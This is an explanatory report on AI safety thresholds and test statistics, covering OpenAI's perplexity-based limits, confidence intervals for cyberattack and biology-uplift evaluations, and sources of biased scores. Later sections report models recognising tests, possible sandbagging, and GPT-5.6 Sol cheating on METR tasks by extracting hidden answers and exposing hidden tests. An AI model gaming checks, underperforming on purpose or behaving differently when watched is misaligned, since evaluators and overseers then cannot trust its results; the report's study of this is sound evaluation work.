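| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| About 0.68 to 0.7 | Unknown | 50–51% |

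Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as perplexity falls, partly because models will become more aware that someone is testing them.

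He also thinks there may be little time, because AI could produce a rush of discoveries in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. He doubts that research on monitoring would keep up. OpenAI's scores already improved steeply in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

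PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that the proposal has no number for the first limit and no date. The proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

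### From a handful of scores to a limit

Pachocki's argument depends on perplexity tracking what models can do, but OpenAI's own graph includes almost three years when it hardly did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after the pretraining stage.

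Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. This is a serious problem for his proposal. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit somewhat below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have developed its reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 without reaching it. Training compute became a poor measure of ability in the same period and for the same reason, so using the two measures together would not have helped much.

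The argument also links particular abilities to particular scores, but all the examples come from one company, whose models improved in many ways at once. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubts it shows that lower perplexity caused them, because everything about these models tends to improve over time. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the one that scored 0.76. If the new model also had better training in reasoning, that could explain some of the jump.

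OpenAI could test this by giving an old and a new base model the same later training and comparing their results on the same unsolved problems. It could then give copies of one base model the old and the new kind of later training separately. If the base model made most of the difference, Pachocki's case would be much stronger. The scores he published can't separate the two explanations.

Even if scores and abilities were really connected, nobody would have known where to put the limit. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same point about the graph. Someone setting a limit just after GPT-4 would have had two scores, 0.99 and 0.91, and no reason to think that 0.8 mattered more than 0.85. Also, if a company skips from a model at 0.85 to one at 0.79,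 any new ability will seem to arrive at 0.79, and nobody learns what a model at 0.82 could have done.

The window of 0.68 to 0.7 is an extrapolation from these few cases. Pachocki says that he doesn't know what abilities to expect there and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. How large a step it would be depends on another unknown, the lowest score that any model could achieve. Some text is unpredictable however intelligent the reader, so the floor is above 0, but nobody knows by how much. Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove this share of the remaining avoidable error:

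0.07 ÷ (0.76 − 0.60) ≈ 44% if the floor is 0.60

0.07 ÷ (0.76 − 0.30) ≈ 15% if the floor is 0.30

Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow as perplexity nears its floor, while each small gain represents a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, later limits would have to be closer together than earlier ones, and small measurement errors would matter more.

Such errors may already affect the graph. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and compute, worries that its shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of text. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new method used 10% fewer tokens for the same code, the score of a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would worsen from 0.91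 to 1.01, because the same total error would be spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change of that size could make real progress after GPT-4 look like stagnation.

The choice of text also matters. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the comparison because they had trained on so little code that their scores would be a poor measure of their general abilities. The same problem could affect newer models, since a company that trained on more code would improve its model's score without necessarily making the model better at biology.

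### Comparing one company with another

A common limit also needs scores that mean the same thing at every company, and Pachocki concedes that they don't yet. Developers train on different data, test on different text and split that text differently. An invented example shows how misleading the last of these can be. Two models read the same 1,000 bytes of code. Model A splits it into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.80, and Model B into 200 tokens with an average error of 0.95:

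Model A: 250 × 0.80 = 200

Model B: 200 × 0.95 = 190

Model A has the better log-perplexity, but Model B predicts the code better overall. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens corrects this. Model A then scores 0.29 bits per byte and Model B scores 0.27.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this correction in his reply to OpenAI. Microsoft is so far the only other developer known to have published a score. With OpenAI's permission, it ran the base model from its October announcement on OpenAI's text and got 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies split text in the same way. However, Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case and said the industry would need other datasets.

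A private codebase makes a good test dataset because other companies' models are unlikely to have seen it. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures without access to the code, as TechCrunch noted in reporting relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If OpenAI published the code, other developers could repeat the measurement, but later models might train on it and score well from memory. An independent body could instead keep the test data secret and run every company's models on it.

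A binding limit would also change companies' incentives. They now want low perplexity, but a company near the limit would benefit from a higher score, and it is easy to make a model worse at predicting one kind of text. For example, the company could leave much of the relevant code out of pretraining, measure perplexity, and then train the model on that code. To guard against this, regulators would need to test on several kinds of text without telling companies which ones, and repeat the measurement on the finished model. Compute is harder to disguise because chips and electricity use leave records.

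### The case for using it anyway

Most of these objections are to perplexity as a precise measure of danger. Its strongest advantage as a warning that a model needs closer examination is that nobody has to name the danger in advance. A threshold for biological weapons would miss an ability that its writers never thought of, while a drop in perplexity would alert developers that a model might have abilities that earlier ones lacked. For this purpose, Pachocki needs only the weaker claim that large improvements in prediction often bring surprises, and doesn't need to know what will happen at 0.7.

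Perplexity also stays useful for longer than most tests. Models had largely saturated GPT-3-era benchmarks by the time of GPT-4, whereas they can keep getting better at predicting text until perplexity reaches its floor. Pachocki admits that perplexity corresponds to no task anyone cares about, but this is partly why it stays useful.

Developers can estimate a model's perplexity before a large training run. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes predicting the model's final error on the company's internal code from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company could therefore forecast that a planned model would cross a limit while it still had time to prepare. The forecast works only if the small runs and the large one use the same methods, so adopting a newly discovered method halfway through could make the forecast inaccurate.

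Unlike compute, perplexity also reflects improvements in efficiency. If a company halves the operations needed to train a model, its compute falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute alone, but was not sure it was the right measure for slowing AI development. Efficiency gains appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. A limit on perplexity also applies whether people or machines found the improvement. It therefore avoids the question of how much of a company's progress to credit to AI, which complicates Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

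Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Mowshowitz adds that the first thing to learn is how quickly scores are changing within each company's own models, and that comparisons between companies can wait. This is a sensible place to begin, because a sudden drop in score from one model to the next would justify more testing even if nobody could say how the company compared with its rivals. An unchanged score would not justify skipping the tests, as GPT-5.2 shows.

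### The follow-up and the other developers

OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November in a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It now called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it with other evaluations to set a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI said the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found monitoring harder as models become more capable. The post did not cover how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

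Altman and Brockman also want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Perplexity is poorly suited to setting them. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people guess the next token in ordinary text and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. Models had therefore overtaken people on this measure before ChatGPT existed, and well before they could do most of the work that people do. A limit relative to human ability would have to be based on the other evaluations, which OpenAI has not specified.

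Amodei also published an essay the same day. He called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WSOC-TV. His proposal is close to OpenAI's second principle, but it doesn't endorse perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, and complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative.

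Anthropic has not published its own scores. Nathan Calvin, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, suspects they appear in the unredacted version of METR's report on the company, though he has no inside information. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to release the scores or explain why it can't. He suggests securities law may be the obstacle, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and is in a "quiet period" until 14 December. Investors might ask why such an important number was missing from its prospectus.

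## What a small number of test results can show

Log-perplexity averages a model's errors over many tokens, but a simulated cyberattack produces only one success or failure per run, and testers can rarely do many runs. The developer has to use those few results to estimate how often the model would succeed in general.

Suppose that a model has a true success rate of 30%, meaning that it would succeed in 30% of an endless series of runs, and that testers run it ten times. Three successes is the likeliest result, but it happens only 27% of the time. The testers would see five or more successes 15% of the time, and about one such test in 35 would produce none at all. Statisticians call the difference between the observed rate and the true rate *sampling error*. Its typical size, the *standard error*, is

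√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. With a true rate of 30%, ten runs give a standard error of 14 percentage points and 1,000 runs give 1.4 points. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Since testers don't know the true rate, they report a range of rates that fit their results. A *95% confidence interval* comes from a method that produces a range containing the true rate in 95% of tests. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly when there are few runs or when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Both conditions are common in tests of dangerous abilities, so the calculations below use exact methods for small samples.

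### No successes at all

A developer hoping to rule out a dangerous ability would like to see the model fail every time. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the model would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests. When n is above about 30, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n.

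| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that fails ten times in a row might still succeed a quarter of the time. To show that Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, the limit in xAI's 2025 framework, testers would need to ask at least 59 questions and get no answers. Showing that a model's success rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no successes, or about 4,700 runs with one.

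The same formula gives a lower bound on the success rate when a model always succeeds. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), two OpenAI models finished a simulated network attack in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Its true success rate could still be as low as 0.05<sup>1/12</sup>, or 78%. A setup error also gave the models more access to the network than AISI intended, which the confidence bound doesn't account for.

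Mathur reports a median cost of $168 for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. Developers can afford thousands of runs when a test consists of short questions that a computer marks, but seldom when each run is a long attack.

### Three successes in ten

Most results fall between these extremes. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

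The exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true success rate of 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of such tests, and at 65% it would succeed three or fewer times in about 2.5% of them. A developer that cared only about the upper bound could put the whole 5% error probability at that end, as the formula for zero successes does, which would lower the bound to 61%.

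This interval is very wide, but how much that matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is whether a model can complete the attack at all, one success is enough to cross it, though no number of failures can prove that the model can't. If the threshold is succeeding at least half the time, ten runs are too few to tell whether the model meets it.

It also matters how many attempts an attacker gets. If the attacker can try ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

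1 − (1 − 0.30)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%

Even a 7% success rate, the bottom of the interval, gives the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts. The uncertainty about a single run therefore matters much less to someone defending against a persistent attacker. But AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a better-guarded network, a failed first attempt might prevent further ones.

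Testers can get more information from each run by recording partial progress. If they count only finished attacks, a model that always fails at step 31 gets the same score as one that always fails at step 2. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

### Which number to compare with the limit

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model's success rate on The Last Ones exceeds some limit. The developer could compare the limit with the estimate of 30%, the lower bound of 7% or the upper bound of 65%. The table shows the result of each comparison for four invented limits.

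| Limit | Estimate (30%) | Lower bound (7%) | Upper bound (65%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Over | Over | Over |
| 20% | Over | Under | Over |
| 50% | Under | Under | Over |
| 70% | Under | Under | Under |

The same ten runs lead to opposite decisions under a 20% limit and a 50% limit, so a threshold is incomplete unless its authors say which limit they will use.

The choice also affects how much a developer will want to test. A developer that acts only when the lower bound exceeds the limit benefits from running fewer tests. If it ran the attack just twice and the model succeeded both times, the lower bound would be only 16%, which is still under a 20% limit. A developer that acts unless the upper bound is under the limit has a reason to run more tests, since it would need at least 14 runs without a success to clear a model. Using the estimate alone creates no obvious incentive either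 way, but the decision is little better than chance when the model's true rate is close to the limit. The right choice depends on who has the burden of proof and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### A trial with 153 novices

The problem is harder when testers compare two groups of people, because both groups' results contain sampling error. One example is Active Site's laboratory trial, whose outcome the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

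Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

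The participants had five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the middle three tasks.

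Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The first rate divided by the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

The trial was this uncertain because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

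After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The two intervals happen to end at the same number, although they measure different things.

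A limit of 5 on uplift is well above this interval, so on these figures the models of mid-2025 were below it. The estimate of 1.42 suggests that they were also below a limit of 2, but the interval extends to 2.62, so the trial didn't rule out that they had reached it. The permitted uplift of 1.5 in the pathogen example is even closer to the estimate.

A developer can also use a credible interval to estimate the probability that the true uplift is above the limit. If the logarithm of the uplift roughly follows a bell curve, the reported interval implies about a 13% chance that the true uplift is above 2 and a 41% chance that it is above 1.5. The same approximation gives an 85% chance that AI helped at all, close to the 85.5% from the researchers' full model. A developer could then decide what probability it will tolerate instead of arguing about which end of the interval to use.

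The limit has to specify whether it applies to one task or to the whole process. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. The researchers' model gave only 1.32 for the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The gains evidently didn't compound that way, perhaps because people who succeed at one task often succeed at the next too.

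A larger trial would have narrowed these intervals, but it would still have measured only how much mid-2025 models helped a group of mostly undergraduates. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only on day 28. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Someone more skilled or more determined might get much more help.

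The trial also left out parts of a real project that might be harder, or where AI might help more, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer can use it as evidence about those models and similar users, but would be wrong to apply the upper bound of 2.62 to a model released in late 2026.

### When results are not independent

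All the formulas so far assume that test results are independent. They often aren't, because several questions may depend on the same fact or describe the same experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment will probably get all the questions about it wrong.

Statisticians can correct for this by calculating an effective number of questions. If a test has n questions in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number is

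n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For 100 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 100 ÷ 3, or about 33. In the invented example of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the cut-off was 80% and one model scored 68%. If that test had 100 independent questions, the 95% interval would run from about 59% to 77%, which excludes the cut-off. If the questions were correlated as above, the interval would run from about 52% to 84%, and the developer could not rule out that the model had reached 80%.

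Results on the steps of a process are correlated too. Hong and colleagues broke the laboratory tasks into smaller steps and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 they monitored. A fair coin would land heads at least 21 times in 22 tosses only about once in 180,000 tries. But anyone who drops out at an early step also misses every later step in that task, so a small early lead can carry through the rest. Using a model that allows for this, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. This is decent evidence of some benefit, but far weaker than the coin calculation suggests.

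Repeating the same questions many times doesn't make up for having few of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all similar questions. In an extreme case, a model might always answer 10 of 20 questions correctly and always fail the other 10. If testers ask each question 50 times, they know from the 1,000 answers that benchmark accuracy is 50%, but they have still sampled only 20 questions. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy is therefore roughly 28% to 72%. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 47% to 53%, which is too narrow.

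Thresholds concern generalized accuracy, because the risk depends on a model's ability to attack networks in general. The interval of 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview applies only to one simulated network, The Last Ones. The model could not finish a second one, Cooling Tower, when AISI first tested it there. With a hundred more runs on The Last Ones, AISI would have narrowed the interval but learned little about how the model performs on other networks.

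NIST tested its methods on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. Some pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy did not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. The agency favours a statistical model that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. This usually gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions about the data. Testers can also use it to decide whether they need more questions, because results vary mostly from question to question, or more attempts at each question, because the language model answers inconsistently.

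### Testing again and again

Developers test many snapshots of a model during training, and each test is another opportunity for a chance result. Suppose that a developer tests 20 harmless snapshots and that each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm across all 20 is just under 5%. But the developer has to require stronger evidence of danger from each test, so a typical test that would have detected a dangerous model 80% of the time now detects it only about 37% of the time.

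Retesting after an alarm works better. Suppose the developer acts only when a second test, with fresh questions, also gives an alarm. If the two tests are independent, the false-alarm rate for each snapshot is 0.05 × 0.05, again 0.25%, and the developer would catch a dangerous snapshot 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time instead of 37%. The improvement comes from the additional data, which the developer has to collect only after the first alarm.

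Repeated testing can also clear a dangerous model by chance. If a model is exactly at the limit, a test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of wrongly ruling the ability out. A developer that kept testing until it got one reassuring result could have a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tests. To correct for 20 tests, the developer would have to use 0.0025 instead of 0.05 in the formula for zero successes, which doubles the number of runs without a success that each test needs. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 6,000 such runs per test. The developer would need fewer runs if it named in advance the one test that can clear the model.

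Snapshots of the same model share most of their abilities and are often tested on the same questions, so their results are correlated and the chance of a false alarm is usually below 64%. The Bonferroni correction still works but is stricter than necessary. A developer could also divide the 5% unevenly, as medical researchers do when they check a trial before it ends. For example, it could allow 0.1% for each of 19 early snapshots and 3.1% for the finished model, where a false alarm and a missed danger both matter most.

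AISI later tested a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. On its own, this is weak evidence of improvement, because randomly dividing the nine successes between the two sets of ten runs would produce a split at least this uneven 37% of the time. The newer snapshot also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had solved it before. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do, which is a good reason to keep testing despite the false alarms.

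Testing several outcomes creates the same problem as testing several snapshots. In the novice trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded at growing cells. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur 5.9% of the time. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, that probability was 2.5%, which meets the usual 5% threshold. But the researchers compared the groups on four individual tasks as well as on the main outcome. Dividing 5% by four to correct for the task comparisons gives a threshold of 1.25%, which the cell-growing result misses in both analyses.

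### Failures too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that no affordable test would reveal them. If the acceptable rate is one in a billion, the developer needs about three billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model meets it. A popular model may receive that many queries in days, so it could produce harmful answers that never appeared in testing.

Testers usually record only whether a model gave a harmful answer, but a model that refuses a request nearly every time may still have a small chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring that chance. A language model calculates a probability for every token it might produce, so the researchers could work out the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

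They then used the ten most dangerous queries in the sample to predict the worst query in a much larger sample. In an invented example, testers try 1,000 queries. The most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance. The tenth is roughly the worst they would expect among 100 queries, so the size of the exponent shrank by a third, from −6 to −4, when the sample became ten times larger.

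Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to keep shrinking by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the example, it would fall from 4 for 1,000 queries to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the harmful answer, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the worst of the first 1,000.

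The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of no more than 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used the whole sample instead of its most dangerous queries. In a safety test, forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high because it gives false reassurance.

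However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method depends heavily on the few worst queries in the sample. In the invented example, if the worst query had a chance of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues did not give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts, so a developer would have to add its own before comparing a forecast with a limit.

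The method would fail more seriously if the test queries were unlike those the model later received. The researchers assumed both came from the same source, but attackers change their approach when something doesn't work. If one person in a million finds an entirely new way around a model's refusals, the ten worst queries out of 1,000 may give no sign of it. The forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The researchers expect the pattern to continue for billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive.

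Even with a perfect forecast of the worst query, a developer would need to consider the total risk across all queries. If a model receives 10,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. A limit on the risk from the most dangerous single query would not account for this, so a limit meant to prevent any harmful answer has to cover all the queries together.

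### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on automated evaluation. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

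The network asks testers to calculate in advance how many questions they need, run each question several times, and report standard errors or intervals. As best practice, it recommends having the experiments and a draft report approved before anyone starts working with the model. It also wants testers to choose a statistic that suits their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or worst-case results for assessing risk.

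Testers often try many prompts to find one that brings out a model's full ability. If they report the best score on the same questions, some of that score will be luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends using 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and keeping the other 20–30% for the final result. This works well for a large test but leaves too few questions in a small one. A benchmark of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, would have only 8 to 12 left for the final result. If the model failed all 12, the upper bound on its success rate would still be 22%. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each part usually matters more.

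The guide applies mainly to tests that a computer can mark. Many of its practices also suit tests like The Last Ones, in which a model acts on its own over many steps, but the network leaves the difficulties specific to those tests to other documents. The guide also excludes trials with people, such as the one with novices. It does not cover how to interpret results either, so a developer that follows it will report an interval but will have to decide which end to compare with its threshold.

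## When test scores understate a model and how safety margins correct for it

More runs narrow a confidence interval, but they don't correct the error that arises when a test brings out only part of what a model can do. Suppose a model finishes a simulated attack 30% of the time with the tools its testers provide, and 60% of the time with better ones. After 10,000 runs with the weaker tools, the testers would have an interval of about 29% to 31%, but an attacker with the better tools would still succeed 60% of the time. Statisticians call this kind of error *bias* because it shifts every result in the same direction.

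Bias can raise or lower test scores, but several common causes of bias lower them. Developers can remove some of these causes by testing better, but they need a safety margin to account for the rest.

### Why scores come out too low

The simplest reason a test score understates a model is weak elicitation, which means the test fails to draw out the model's full ability. Scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes tasks to a model and lets it use tools. ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how efficiently a model learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score matters more for a safety test because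 an attacker has no reason to use the worse software.

Testers also limit how long a model may work. AISI, the British institute behind the simulated attack The Last Ones, allowed each attempt 100 million tokens. Models were still improving when they reached that limit, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens could expect a higher success rate than AISI measured.

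Other improvements come after the test. A developer may test a model once before release, but its users can keep building better tools around it for as long as they have access. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. A developer that tested only one agent at a time would have missed most of that ability.

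The model being tested may also be unfinished. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its use of data from models that Anthropic had not yet released. When OpenAI tested Astra before release, it treated preliminary evidence as a warning and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It later rated the released model Critical.

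Some models can also recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do worse, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The new models scored slightly lower on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, though he said his worry was more general than a response to these scores. A small drop could just as well reflect chance or a real weakness.

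A safety margin is a poor remedy for sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose. Better tools might typically raise a model's score by 50%, and a developer can set a margin to cover that. But a sandbagging model can score below its ability by any amount, so no fixed margin is large enough.

### Tests that are too easy

A test also understates a model that can pass all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists three benchmarks that the company considers saturated, including ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model scored 100% on a set of small network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The test could not have shown a gap larger than those six points, so Astra might be slightly better than Sol at such attacks or much better.

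AISI built its Zero Energy range, a simulated network for practising attacks, to avoid this problem. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate route to the target. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password in the fictional company's research division.

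In the results AISI announced in December 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and both Astra models had a perfect record. Such a large jump in one generation is a serious problem for early warning. If a developer had set an alert threshold at a 20% success rate and a capability threshold at 80%, GPT-6 Astra would have passed both at once.

A saturated test can still show progress if testers measure time and cost as well as success. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models scored perfectly, but the newer one was about 2.8 times as fast and cost about 61% less.

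AISI regards these results as a minimum and says better harnesses, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. But some features of the range made the attack easier than it would be on a real network. Besides the setup error that gave the models too much access, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections against stolen passwords, and no security team was watching. Nobody can tell from these factors whether the test overstates or understates the danger to a real company.

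### One model, three measurements

The score can also depend on how testers count an answer. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On others, its submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark them.

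METR could treat these attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

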